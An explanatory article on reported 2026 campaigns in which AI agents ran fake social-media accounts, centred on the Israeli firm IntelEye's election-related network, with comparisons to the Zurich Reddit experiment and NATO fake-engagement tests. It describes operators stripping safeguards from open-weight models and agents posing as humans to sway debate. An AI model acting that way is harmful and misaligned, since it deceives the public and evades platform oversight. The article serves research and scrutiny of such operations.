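# IntelEye and Israeli companies' AI-agent bot accounts (September 2026)

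## What was reported in September 2026, and how AI-agent accounts work

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and two private companies in Israel had used AI agents to run networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that operates other software and carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The newspaper relied on unnamed US officials and security researchers. Investigators had traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups, and the two Israeli campaigns to private firms. One of the firms, IntelEye of Tel Aviv, acknowledges running such accounts but describes the work as defensive research.

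Other news organisations summarised the Times article over the next two days. This account relies on their summaries, which agree on the outline. Unless one accepts IntelEye's explanation of its own campaign, all four campaigns were influence operations, meaning organised efforts to shape public debate while hiding who is behind them. The campaigns were fairly crude, according to *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), an agency dispatch reprinted in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune. They mattered to officials because freely available AI had taken over work that used to need many people. Daniel Edelson of the Israeli news site ynet wrote in *"Disturbing and Especially Dangerous"* (2026) that officials in Washington worried most about the US midterm elections in November.

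### Who made the attribution

Attribution means identifying the person, company or state behind a network and giving the evidence for it. US intelligence agencies, large technology companies and outside security experts all worked on these cases. *China, Iran and Israel Allegedly Ran AI Influence Campaigns on Social Media* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Agency, describes the sourcing most clearly. Two people familiar with the Israeli campaigns linked one of the campaigns to IntelEye, but the Times did not disclose these people's jobs or countries. Anadolu Agency reported the investigators' conclusions but not the evidence behind them.

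The anonymity matters less for IntelEye because a co-founder, speaking to the Times by name, confirmed that the company had put AI agents in control of social media accounts. Its purpose in doing so is still disputed. The claim about the other Israeli company has no such support in the coverage, which neither names the firm nor includes a response from it.

Some headlines blurred the line between states and companies. Anadolu Agency's headline listed Israel beside China and Iran, as did *NYT: China, Iran and Israel Are Building Autonomous Bot Armies* (2026), from the Russian-language Israeli site IsraelInfo. Both outlets then reported that private companies had run the Israeli campaigns, and IsraelInfo added, citing the Times's sources, that these companies had no connection to the state. If the sources are right, this establishes who operated the accounts, but not whether anyone paid the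 companies to do it.

### "A Tel Aviv company"

Edelson published two items on ynet within an hour of each other that described the same company differently. The first, a news flash titled *New York Times: Iran, China and Private Companies from Israel Operate "Bot Armies"* (2026), named IntelEye of Tel Aviv and attributed about 1,000 fictitious accounts to it. The second was a longer article, and the text under its headline mentioned only "a Tel Aviv company" that had used AI agents to take control of a thousand accounts and join the discussion of the election. Israeli readers could easily have thought that the Times had exposed two different companies.

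Both items give the same city, number of accounts and subject, so the Tel Aviv company is almost certainly IntelEye. The Jerusalem Post also identified the firm as IntelEye and quoted its co-founder, Maor Sellek, in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The Israel Innovation Authority's directory entry for the company, *INTELEYE LTD*, gives 2023 as its founding year and Sellek as its chief executive.

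The second company is still unidentified. No English or Hebrew news report appears to have named it by early December 2026.

Reports also conflict over which campaigns used DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Gali Fialkov wrote in the Israeli trade press, in *DeepSeek's AI Agents* (2026), that the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli operators had all built their agents on it. The Jerusalem Post tied DeepSeek to IntelEye alone, and IntelEye confirmed using it, according to Walla's *The New Bot Army* (2026). For the other three campaigns, it is safer to say only that they ran on Chinese models that anyone can download.

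### Agents, open-weight models and fake accounts

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds software that gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation, such as the contents of a web page. The model generates text describing the next step. The software carries out that step and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Companies also use this setup to write code and handle customer requests, and it is not inherently deceptive.

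The models in these campaigns were open-weight models, which news reports usually call "open-source". A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to any input. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see misuse or cut a user off. The maker of a hosted model can do both, because people use the model through the maker's servers. OpenAI, for example, cut off two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that it described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

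Developers train most models to refuse certain harmful requests, including requests to run fake accounts, and often add filters for the same purpose. The operators of the reported campaigns had removed these safeguards, according to Edelson.

A fake account claims an identity other than that of the person or company controlling it. It can be fake even if everything it posts is true. Automation alone does not make an account fake. For example, an account that posts earthquake alerts and is labelled as automatic misleads nobody. The Iranian accounts were fake because they posed as ordinary Americans living in big cities.

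Fake accounts existed long before AI agents, and until recently their operators used either scripted bots or paid commenters. A scripted bot follows rules written in advance. For example, it might add one of twenty prepared comments whenever a certain politician's name appears. Scripts are cheap and fast, but they cannot answer a question that the programmer did not foresee, and other users soon notice the repeated sentences. A paid commenter can read a post, respond to its content and keep up an argument for an hour. But each person can manage only so many accounts, wages add up, and employees sometimes quit and talk to journalists. Edelson noted that foreign influence campaigns used to need whole teams of such people.

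An agent-run network is inexpensive, like a script, and has much of a human commenter's flexibility. The model writes a new reply to each post in a tone that suits the account's supposed owner, and one set of machines can do this for hundreds of accounts. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Times that agents offer more than scale because they can "blend in and look more like a human user" (quoted in the Jerusalem Post). He expects such campaigns to become more common.

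It is harder to say how far the operators left the agents alone. Edelson's news flash described bot armies working with no human involvement, but the longer article, published less than an hour later, said there was almost none. Anadolu Agency wrote that the agents handled nearly all stages of a campaign with minimal human intervention. The weaker wording is more believable, because somebody had to choose the aim, set up the machines and pay for them, and presumably somebody looked at the results. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published a month before the Times article, observed that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still kept hostile groups from automating their operations completely.

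In the same publication, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen such groups use agents "extensively at scale." *More sophistication, less slop*, a study by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, supports this. It followed inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, with no major growth. The volume of posts fell by half. The company concluded that the operators were probably using AI to write better posts and probably not to create new accounts. These findings are consistent with the Times report, since a few hundred agents on trial would barely change counts of that size, and the US officials called these cases among the first of their kind. But the findings make it unlikely that agents were already running a large share of the world's fake accounts in the autumn of 2026.

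### The parts of an agent-run network

Such a network has four parts. The first is a supply of accounts. In the campaigns the Times described, agents opened many of the accounts themselves, while IntelEye's co-founder said his company had bought its accounts. Such accounts are traded on a large scale. Meta reported finding about 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant, that had been mass-produced in Pakistan. It believes the makers were storing them for later use, because older accounts attract less suspicion than new ones. Meta treated the stockpile as fraud and did not link it to the campaigns in the Times.

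The second part is the model that generates posts, comments and the details of each invented person. It can generate arguments for either side of a question with equal ease. IntelEye's accounts published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

The third part is the software that lets the model log in, follow other users, publish and reply. Without it, a person would have to copy each text into each account by hand, as operators could already do with chatbots before agents became practical. Most of what was new in the September report was this ability to act, rather than the quality of the writing.

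The last part is a plan that coordinates the accounts by setting which identities exist, which subjects they discuss and when they support one another. A thousand accounts posting at random would seem unconnected, and few people would see any of them. Coordination can make them look like a crowd. It can also raise engagement, meaning the likes, comments, shares and follows that platforms use to decide what to show to more people, so a post with many coordinated comments may reach more people. People can draw up the plan in detail or leave part of it to the agents. *Channeling Augustus*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how agents can work as a team and evaluate one another's output.

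Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, acknowledges in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the number and quality of influence campaigns, but she treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### Coordinated inauthentic behavior

Platforms remove networks without waiting for an answer to that question. Meta removes what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, which it defines as networks of accounts and other assets, such as pages, that work together to mislead people using false identities. The company acts on the deception and the coordination, "not the content posted." The rule applies whatever views the accounts promote and whether the operation is foreign or domestic. Meta has reported on such operations since 2017 and by August 2026 had counted networks that originated in 81 countries and targeted at least 135.

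This is Meta's policy, not a law, and it applies only to Meta's platforms. X and TikTok, where IntelEye's agents were also active, have their own rules. The definition is still useful for judging the Israeli cases because it rules out two defences, that a network posts on both sides of an election and that it is run by a local company in its own country's politics. Either kind of network can still mislead people about who is speaking. The definition also applies whether a person or a program wrote the posts. IntelEye's defence therefore has to rest on its reason for running the accounts.

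## IntelEye and the accounts that discussed Israel's election

IntelEye is a small Israeli company that gathers intelligence from the internet. It offers its services to governments, police forces and businesses that want to know who is behind an account, a threat or a fraud. Until September 2026 the company was little known to the public, and was best known for helping to identify two brothers who allegedly ran a pro-Hamas news channel. The Times report was about accounts that IntelEye itself controlled.

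### Founders, business and money

Startupim, an online database of Israeli start-ups that copies data from the country's Companies Registrar, dates the company's incorporation to 1 June 2023. Ziv Haba, one of the founders, was already working on it in September 2022 while still at the spyware maker NSO Group, according to the US news site The Intercept (2024), which cited social media posts about an event he took part in. Startupim lists two other founders: Maor Sellek, the chief executive and chief technology officer, and Oshrat Kakon Faribai, who heads business development.

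The company's software collects and analyses open-source intelligence, which is information that anyone can in principle obtain, such as public posts and forum messages. IntelEye also monitors the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through special software that hides their identity and location. The company advertises de-anonymisation, or working out the real identity of an anonymous user, as one use of its software.

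An undated directory entry from the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, lists seven employees for IntelEye and describes the company as still in research and development. It also lists IntelEye as a 2023 winner in a programme that helps Israeli industrial companies take part in Horizon, the European Union's research fund. Such support is ordinary for a young technology company and has no visible connection with the accounts.

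It is unclear how much money IntelEye has raised. Startupim lists a total of $578 million, most of it from a Series A round of $486 million and a Series B round of $64.8 million, both in June 2026. These figures are almost certainly wrong. Investors rarely put half a billion dollars into a company with a handful of employees, and a Series B round is normally larger than the Series A and comes at least a year later. New investors also usually receive new shares, but the registry events on the same page include only one share issue, in January 2026. The Innovation Authority's entry lists additional funding as zero.

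IntelEye's founders have given conflicting accounts of whether Shalev Hulio, a founder and former chief executive of NSO Group, invested in the company. In April 2024, Haba told the newspaper Israel Hayom that Hulio had invested, as had Dovi Frances, co-founder of the US venture capital firm Group 11 (Greenwood 2024, *Israeli company helps take down Hamas propaganda machine online*). A month later, Sellek told The Intercept that Hulio held no shares in IntelEye, and declined to explain why Haba had called him an investor. Haba and Sellek could both be right, for instance if Hulio had lent the company money or invested through another firm, but neither offered that explanation.

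The founders' own past at NSO is better established. NSO makes Pegasus, which secretly extracts data from phones. The Intercept identified both Haba and Sellek as former NSO employees two years before the accounts came to light. ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which reproduces much of the Times article, also describes IntelEye's founders as NSO alumni. The US government blacklisted NSO after evidence emerged that Pegasus had enabled human rights abuses, so readers have reason to want more than the founders' word that their experiment was harmless.

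### The Gaza Now case

The best-documented example of IntelEye's usual work is its investigation of Gaza Now, a Telegram channel that grew from 340,000 subscribers to nearly 1.9 million after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli security officials could not identify the people running it and turned to IntelEye, which was already helping several ministries for free, according to Greenwood. More than half the company's employees were away on war service. The rest examined digital wallets, cryptocurrency accounts and online habits, and concluded that two brothers, Mohammed Ayyash in Gaza and Mustafa Ayyash in Austria, ran the channel.

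Israel Hayom reported some results that were wrong or exaggerated. Greenwood wrote that Austrian police had arrested Mustafa Ayyash and that the channel had nearly shut down. Prosecutors in Linz told The Intercept that they were investigating him for financing terrorism, and that officers had searched his home and seized documents and devices but had not arrested him. He says he is innocent. The channel was still running in May 2024 with hundreds of thousands of followers. Mohammed Ayyash was reportedly killed in Gaza in November 2023. Privacy experts doubted that the brothers had been hard to find, since much of the information may already have been public.

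The case makes IntelEye's explanation of its own accounts more plausible, because a company that unmasks people online has an obvious use for knowing how AI-run accounts behave and how to spot them. But it also shows that IntelEye had worked closely with the Israeli state. Unpaid wartime help does not contradict the investigators' finding that private companies ran the Israeli campaigns, though it is a reason to ask whether any official knew about the accounts.

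### What the accounts did

IntelEye built its agents on DeepSeek. News reports do not give the model's version or explain how the company adapted it, and they leave it unclear whether IntelEye removed the model's safeguards. Edelson wrote as though all the operators had removed them, but US officials cited in the Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) said that operators had turned them off "in most of the cases".

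This detail affects how to read Sellek's defence. He told the Times that the company wanted to understand how people could misuse "models with insufficient safeguards", The Jerusalem Post reported. The work could have measured how much DeepSeek's safeguards prevented only if IntelEye used the model as its makers published it. If the company removed the safeguards first, it could have learned only what the model does without them, which is still useful to know because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them too.

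Sellek says the company then bought 10,000 accounts and gave the agents control of them, although only about 1,000 were operational. The network was active on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. A US security official told the Times that its accounts replied to posts and comments about Israel's national election, due in October 2026, and published material both supporting and opposing Netanyahu.

Sellek describes a more limited task, saying the agents commented on posts to boost engagement. A hostile comment can do this as well as a friendly one, especially if it provokes real people to reply, so an agent that attacked Netanyahu under one of his own posts could have brought him more readers. Judging which side the network helped, if either, would require knowing which posts the agents chose as well as what they wrote.

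Sellek said the agents were not very successful, but the coverage includes no figures to support this. The phrase could mean that few people replied, few people saw the comments, or the platforms suspended accounts before they could do much.

The dates are vague too. The Times placed the campaign in the summer of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews, and the US official said that social media companies and US intelligence had learned of it "earlier this year". The accounts were therefore active in the last months before the vote. Someone testing how agents can be misused could have picked a less sensitive subject, such as football or a television series. But people fear this kind of misuse most in elections, and comments about football might not have shown how platforms and users respond to political ones.

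### The officials' version and Sellek's

The Times's sources and Sellek agree on more than a reader would guess from the headlines. The table compares their statements, as ChinaTechNews and The Jerusalem Post reported them.

| | US officials and others familiar with the campaigns | Maor Sellek |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the accounts | AI agents created them | IntelEye bought them |
| Number | Thousands | 10,000 bought, about 1,000 working |
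| Control | AI agents | AI agents |
| Activity | Replies to posts and comments about the election; material for and against Netanyahu | Comments on posts to boost engagement |
| Purpose | To sway opinions and inflame issues (said of all four campaigns together) | Defensive research and testing |
| Quality or success | Crude (said of all four campaigns together) | Not very successful |

Both sides accept that IntelEye had AI agents run accounts on real platforms and write comments that real users could read. In the remarks quoted by news outlets, Sellek does not deny that the accounts discussed the election or argued both for and against the prime minister.

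The figure of about 1,000 accounts that much of the Israeli coverage reported appears to come from the company. The US official spoke of thousands. Both may have been describing the same network, since Sellek's figure covers only the accounts that worked, and a count of every account the agents tried to use could easily reach several thousand.

The two explanations of where the accounts came from are harder to reconcile. The agents may have opened some accounts besides those IntelEye bought. They may also have given the purchased accounts new names, pictures and biographies, so that investigators took them for new ones. Or the official, who had been briefed on the campaign and may not have investigated it personally, may have described IntelEye's accounts in a way that fitted the other campaigns better. The platforms could probably settle this from their registration records, which normally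 include when each account was opened and with what email address or phone number.

Knowing whether the agents opened the fake accounts themselves or received them ready-made would show more clearly what the agents could do. An agent that opens its own account has to get past the platform's checks on new users, which exist largely to stop automated sign-ups.

The main dispute is about purpose, and neither side has published much evidence on it. The officials and researchers who spoke of swaying opinions were describing the four campaigns as a group. In ChinaTechNews's version of the official's description, the official explains what IntelEye's accounts did but not what the company wanted from them. Sellek, a co-founder with a strong interest in being believed, told the Times, "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns." He said the work would also help the company detect such activity.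 IntelEye does not appear to have published a study plan, results or a detection tool from the work.

No report names a client or mentions a payment, but companies in this business rarely disclose whom they work for, so there may still have been a client. Nobody has published a list of the accounts' names, the exact dates they started and stopped, or any examples of their posts. No platform appears to have published details of action against them, although the US official said that social media companies had noticed the activity. Examples of the posts would be the easiest of these details to provide, since IntelEye could release them without revealing anything about a client.

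### Buying accounts and "taking over" accounts

Edelson's longer article described what the agents did to the thousand accounts as *hishtaltut*, Hebrew for "taking over", which can also mean seizing a building or hijacking a plane. A reader could reasonably conclude that IntelEye had hacked a thousand Israelis' accounts and posted in their names, especially after learning that its founders came from a company whose product breaks into phones.

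By contrast, Sellek said that IntelEye bought the accounts and then let its software run them. No news report appears to accuse the company of breaking into real users' accounts. The coverage does not reveal where the accounts came from before the sale. Some sellers register accounts in bulk under invented names, while others sell accounts that once belonged to real people, sometimes after stealing them.

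By Sellek's numbers, the company bought 10,000 accounts and about 1,000 of them worked, so each working account cost about ten times the purchase price. In general, the cost of a working account is the purchase price divided by the share of accounts that work.

No outlet has reported what IntelEye paid. As an illustration, if each account cost between 10 cents and $1, the whole purchase would have cost between $1,000 and $10,000, or $1 to $10 for each working account.

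The formula also shows why platforms gain so much from catching the last few accounts. If half of the purchased accounts fail, the operator's cost per working account doubles. Raising the failure rate from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies that cost by five, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten again. In IntelEye's case, a 99 per cent failure rate would have left about 100 working accounts out of 10,000, each costing a hundred times the purchase price.

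The calculation assumes that the other 9,000 accounts were useless from the start. In the reported remarks, Sellek does not say whether they never worked or worked until a platform suspended them. If they worked for a while, the cost per comment or per day of activity would be a fairer measure. Some sellers might also replace accounts that fail, which would lower the price.

The price of the accounts also leaves out computing, staff time and any service used to make the accounts appear to connect from different places. A few months of one engineer's salary would probably exceed $10,000. A small company could still plausibly have paid for the project itself, as Sellek's explanation implies. The low cost does not rule out a client, because a political campaign could easily afford it too.

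### Why post both for and against Netanyahu?

The two-sided posting supports IntelEye's defence less than it may seem to, even though people usually expect an influence operation to take a side. The reports do not say how the posts divided. If 950 accounts had supported Netanyahu and 50 had opposed him, the network would still have published material on both sides. The reports also do not say whether each account kept to one opinion, as a real voter usually would, or whether the same account praised and attacked the prime minister on the same day.

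A genuine test could well have produced posts on both sides. A researcher might want to know whether DeepSeek would write propaganda for one camp but refuse to for the other, or whether platforms removed one kind of account faster. Splitting the accounts equally between the two sides would allow these comparisons. It might also reduce the risk of swaying the debate, but would not remove it, because one side's posts may be more persuasive or reach more people. A plan written before the accounts went live, with a fixed end date and a list of what the company intended to measure, would be strong evidence that this was a test.

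The size of the purchase is harder to explain as a simple test. If the aim was to estimate what share of purchased accounts platforms would block, a few hundred would have been enough. If the true survival rate were 10 per cent, a random sample of 100 accounts would give a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 would reduce this to about 2 points, and 10,000 to about 0.6. Few practical decisions would depend on that extra precision. IntelEye may have had other reasons to buy so many, such as expecting most of them to fail, wanting to study how a large group of agents coordinates, or needing many examples to train software that detects fake accounts. Project records would show which of these applied.

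An effort to inflame debate could have looked much the same from outside. An operator who wants people to argue, and does not mind who wins, gains from supplying both sides, because two accounts that quarrel beneath a post can draw in real users, whose replies push the post further. This is awkward for IntelEye because Sellek himself says that the agents were trying to boost engagement, and an experiment in doing that might produce the same comments as an attempt to stir up anger. Signs of an effort to inflame would include the network's own accounts regularly provoking one another, agents seeking out the most divisive posts, and comments becoming harsher whenever harsh ones drew more replies.

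The operator may also have been building up the accounts for later use. Months of comments give an account a history and perhaps some followers, which make it more useful for a later campaign. A company with groups of accounts on both sides could offer them to a client from either camp, or use them to demonstrate its technology. If that was the aim, each account would probably keep a stable identity, post about ordinary subjects as well as politics, and collect followers among people who shared its supposed views. The company would probably also keep the accounts after it had gathered its data. Whether they went quiet after 18 September is weak evidence either way, since almost any operator would stop once a newspaper had exposed the network.

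These explanations can overlap. IntelEye could have begun with a real experiment and then noticed that its software for studying fake accounts could also be used to run them. Dated copies of its instructions to the agents would help establish whether that happened. An agent usually works from a written goal, and its operator can save every version, whereas managers of paid commenters can give instructions aloud and leave no record. If IntelEye kept the instructions, they would show whether it asked the agents to test detection, provoke arguments or win followers, and whether the request changed as the election approached.

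## Was it research? A comparison with the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

IntelEye says in its defence that its accounts were a live test, an experiment run on a real platform among users who do not know they are part of it. If so, that explains why the company ran the accounts, but it does not settle whether it should have. In April 2025 a University of Zurich team admitted running a live test on a Reddit forum. Reddit, the forum's moderators and other academics condemned the experiment, even though hardly anyone doubted that it was research.

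### The experiment on r/changemyview

The team chose r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing can award it a "delta", which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

The researchers created 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. A language model wrote the comments, and the researchers said they had checked each one to make sure it was not harmful. The accounts had invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit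 draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' preliminary write-up, reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by people. For some comments, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts so that the first could adapt its argument to that person.

A delta records what someone said soon after reading a comment, and the change of mind may not last. The invented identities also gave the accounts an advantage over honest commenters. An argument about abuse may carry more weight if the writer claims to have survived it, so some of the difference may have come from lying about personal experience rather than from better reasoning.

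### The complaint and the university's response

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it had run for months, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April 2025. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. A faculty ethics commission investigated and formally warned the lead researcher, but the university stood by its approval of the study. According to Retraction Watch, the university said it had no power to stop publication and called the risks "minimal".

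Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the work an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). He said the company was considering legal action. The university had argued that the findings were too important to suppress. Days later, after Lee's comments, it announced that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had worked, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

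The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the experiment. They argued that people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views, that telling them about the AI would have ruined the study, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The second argument is a good reason for not telling the individual posters, because people may well judge a comment differently if they know a machine wrote it. It does not explain why the team never asked the moderators, who could have kept the secret, though perhaps the researchers expected them to refuse.

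One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum had taken part in other studies and was happy to help researchers who asked first. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on people who had not consented. Such a test can show how persuasive other readers find a model's arguments, though not how the original poster would have answered them.

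Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more worried about the forum. She asked whether it could still do its job if members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. Her objection applies even if the comments persuaded nobody, which matters for IntelEye because Sellek defends himself partly by claiming that his agents were not very successful.

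### Testing agents on other agents

Researchers can avoid deceiving the public by building an imitation of a social network and filling it with AI agents. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) did this with 50 agents in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users who had discussed the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents leaned towards the campaign's views and half leaned against them.

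Each simulation ran for 50 rounds. In every round, the software showed each agent a selection of posts and the response to its own earlier posts, and the agent generated its next action, such as posting, commenting, sharing or following. The researchers varied how much information the ten campaign agents had. In the simplest version, each had only the goal. In the next, each also had a list of its teammates. In the most elaborate, the ten agents proposed strategies every five rounds, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a plan.

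Giving the campaign agents a list of their teammates had a larger effect than having them plan together. Even without the list, 82 per cent of their shares were of one another's posts. The figure rose to 96 per cent with the list, and was 94 per cent when they also planned regularly. The ordinary agents, which simulated the public, shared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times without the list, 1.02 times with it, and 1.19 times when the campaign agents also planned together. The number of comments hardly changed.

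This suggests that the operator of a real network would not have to script much, because telling the agents which accounts are on their side might be enough to make them support one another. This finding would be useful to anyone building software to detect such networks, and Orlando and colleagues made it without misleading any voters.

The simulation could not show how people would respond, because every member of its public was a language model. Among the ordinary agents that leaned towards the campaign, more than 80 per cent had adopted the hashtag after seeing ten campaign posts. Real supporters might be much slower, or might ignore it. The researchers also ran each version only three times, and nobody in the simulation was trying to catch the campaign.

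Newer simulations give researchers more control. *IO Factory* (2026) lets them vary a campaign's stage and the posts that simulated users see, then compare the results with a baseline. This makes it easier to identify what caused an effect inside the simulation, but simulations cannot replace evidence from Facebook or X, whose detection systems outsiders cannot copy.

### Buying fake engagement to test the platforms

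The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, based in Riga, studies those detection systems directly. Since 2019 its researchers have bought fake likes, comments and followers to find out whether platforms remove them. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers opened 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They paid ten suppliers, who used about 30,000 fake accounts to engage with those posts.

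Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers found that 82 per cent of those accounts on X had disappeared, compared with 39 per cent on Facebook, 22 per cent on Instagram and 4 per cent on TikTok, the other three platforms that IntelEye used. By Sellek's numbers, about 90 per cent of IntelEye's purchased accounts did not work, which is worse than the result on any of the four. The comparison is rough because the NATO centre counted only accounts that had worked at least once, but it suggests that many of IntelEye's accounts were useless when the company bought them, or that its agents were unusually easy to detect.

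The centre also recorded the average price of a fake account, which was about 9 euro cents on Facebook, 7 on TikTok and roughly 1 each on Instagram and X. At those prices, 10,000 accounts divided equally among the four platforms would have cost about €450. Older or more convincing accounts would cost more, but the low price makes the size of IntelEye's purchase less suspicious, because a company could spend that much without thinking very hard about how many accounts it needed.

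Part of the 2025 test resembled what IntelEye says it was doing. The researchers connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to tools that made pictures and videos and to a program that published the results through their fake accounts. After set-up, the system ran without human help. The researchers also wrote software that automatically opened accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, although Facebook and Bluesky suspended such accounts at once. The centre therefore showed, without joining an argument about an election, that automated programs could open accounts and fill them with AI-written posts.

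The design was not harmless. The researchers also placed adverts through fake accounts they had bought, and the adverts received 206,234 views, presumably many from real people. They paid suppliers in the industry that the centre wants platforms to stop, although the ten cryptocurrency payments totalled only about $230. But the researchers kept the fake comments on their own posts, chose non-political subjects and published their findings.

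The researchers also contacted the platforms after the test. Only TikTok replied, and it removed the fake activity only from the posts they had reported to it. In the previous round, NATO StratCom COE had discussed its preliminary results with social media companies a month before it finished *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2024).

### Questions for a live test

These studies suggest a few questions to ask about any live test. The first is whether a simulation would have been enough, which depends on what the company wanted to learn. Sellek gave two aims: to understand how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and to improve detection. The table treats them separately.

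| Question | IntelEye | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could a closed simulation have shown how people might misuse the model? | Yes | Orlando and colleagues studied coordinated agents this way |
| Could a closed simulation have shown whether platforms catch the accounts? | No | Outsiders cannot copy the platforms' detection systems |
| Did anyone outside the company review the plan? | Not known | The coverage mentions no reviewer |
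| Did the company tell the platforms? | Not known | A US official said they had learned of the activity, but not how |
| Did the company limit harm to bystanders by keeping the test away from them? | No | The agents replied to public posts about the election |
| Did the company label or remove the accounts afterwards? | Not known | Nobody has published a list of them |
| Did the company publish results? | No | None appear to exist as of early December 2026 |

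If IntelEye kept records, it could quickly answer every question marked "not known". One favourable answer would not be enough, though. The Zurich team had its university's approval but still received a formal warning and could not publish its paper.

Researchers can have good reasons to keep a live test secret while it runs, but those reasons mostly disappear when it ends. The Zurich team told the moderators about its experiment, and they published a list of the accounts so members could check whether they had argued with one. Israelis who replied to IntelEye's accounts have no way of finding out. The company appears to have said nothing in public about the test until the Times reported on it.

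### How well IntelEye's defence holds up

A company that wants to detect AI-run accounts needs realistic examples of them, and a simulation may not provide any. Cyabra, a company that identifies fake accounts, helps explain why in its analysis for the publication by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. Older bots mostly posted on their own pages and promoted one another. Newer ones comment on posts by journalists, influencers and public figures, where real people are already talking, and their comments match the post's subject and tone. Sellek's agents also commented on posts to boost engagement. Software trained only on likes the NATO centre bought would probably be poor at spotting them.

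A researcher who runs the accounts also knows for certain which ones are fake. Cyabra studied 3,622 profiles that discussed Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025 and classed 22 per cent as inauthentic. Some of those judgements may be wrong, and an outside analyst often has no way to check. IntelEye would know which accounts were its own, so it could measure how many of them its software detected and how many real people it wrongly flagged as fake.

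Asking permission might have spoiled the test, because a platform could have refused, or agreed and then watched the accounts more closely than usual. In its response to the NATO centre, TikTok dealt with the fake activity it knew about but missed similar activity elsewhere, so a test it had approved in advance might have made its defences look better than they were.

All of this supports some kind of live test, but not the one IntelEye describes. The company could have started with a simulation, moved on to a few dozen accounts on a harmless subject, and used political comments only if the earlier results gave it a reason to. It could also have studied fake accounts that other people were already running, as Cyabra did, which is less precise but adds no deception.

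The choice of an election as the setting is the hardest part to defend. Unlike people on r/changemyview, Israelis reading about their own election had not asked strangers to argue with them, and they could not tell that some of the accounts supporting or attacking the prime minister were bots. Even if the comments changed few votes, they could have given voters a reason to doubt that other commenters were real, which is the damage Gilbert described.

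IntelEye's scale made the risk harder to control. It had about 1,000 working accounts, compared with the Zurich team's 13. The Zurich team could easily read its 1,700 comments over several months. If each of IntelEye's accounts had posted five comments a day, and each comment took 30 seconds to check, the company would have needed about 42 hours of reading every day. A firm with a handful of employees could not have managed that. It may have used filters or checked a sample, but no such precaution appears in the coverage.

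Sellek may be telling the truth about why his company ran the accounts. On the available evidence, the project was still badly designed as research. It used too many accounts, chose an unnecessarily sensitive subject and published no results. The lack of published results is the easiest flaw to fix. Even a late report, if detailed, would let others use whatever the company learned and judge whether it was worth the deception.

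### Platform rules and research

A test can break a platform's rules even if its purpose is good. The Zurich researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. A moderator told Retraction Watch that they had also broken Reddit's own rule against misleading impersonation, because they had used accounts that posed as a Black man and a survivor of sexual assault.

The NATO centre ran into the same problem. Two months into the centre's 2025 test, Bluesky had removed all the accounts the researchers opened there to publish posts, and X had removed two of four. Both platforms cited inauthentic behaviour. The decision was correct from their point of view, because the accounts were fake and had bought followers.

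Meta, X and TikTok do not appear to offer a general exemption for researchers who run fake accounts among ordinary users. All three have invited outsiders to report security flaws, but those programmes are meant for software faults, such as a bug that exposes private messages. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to some of their data, but it does not permit those researchers to post under false names.

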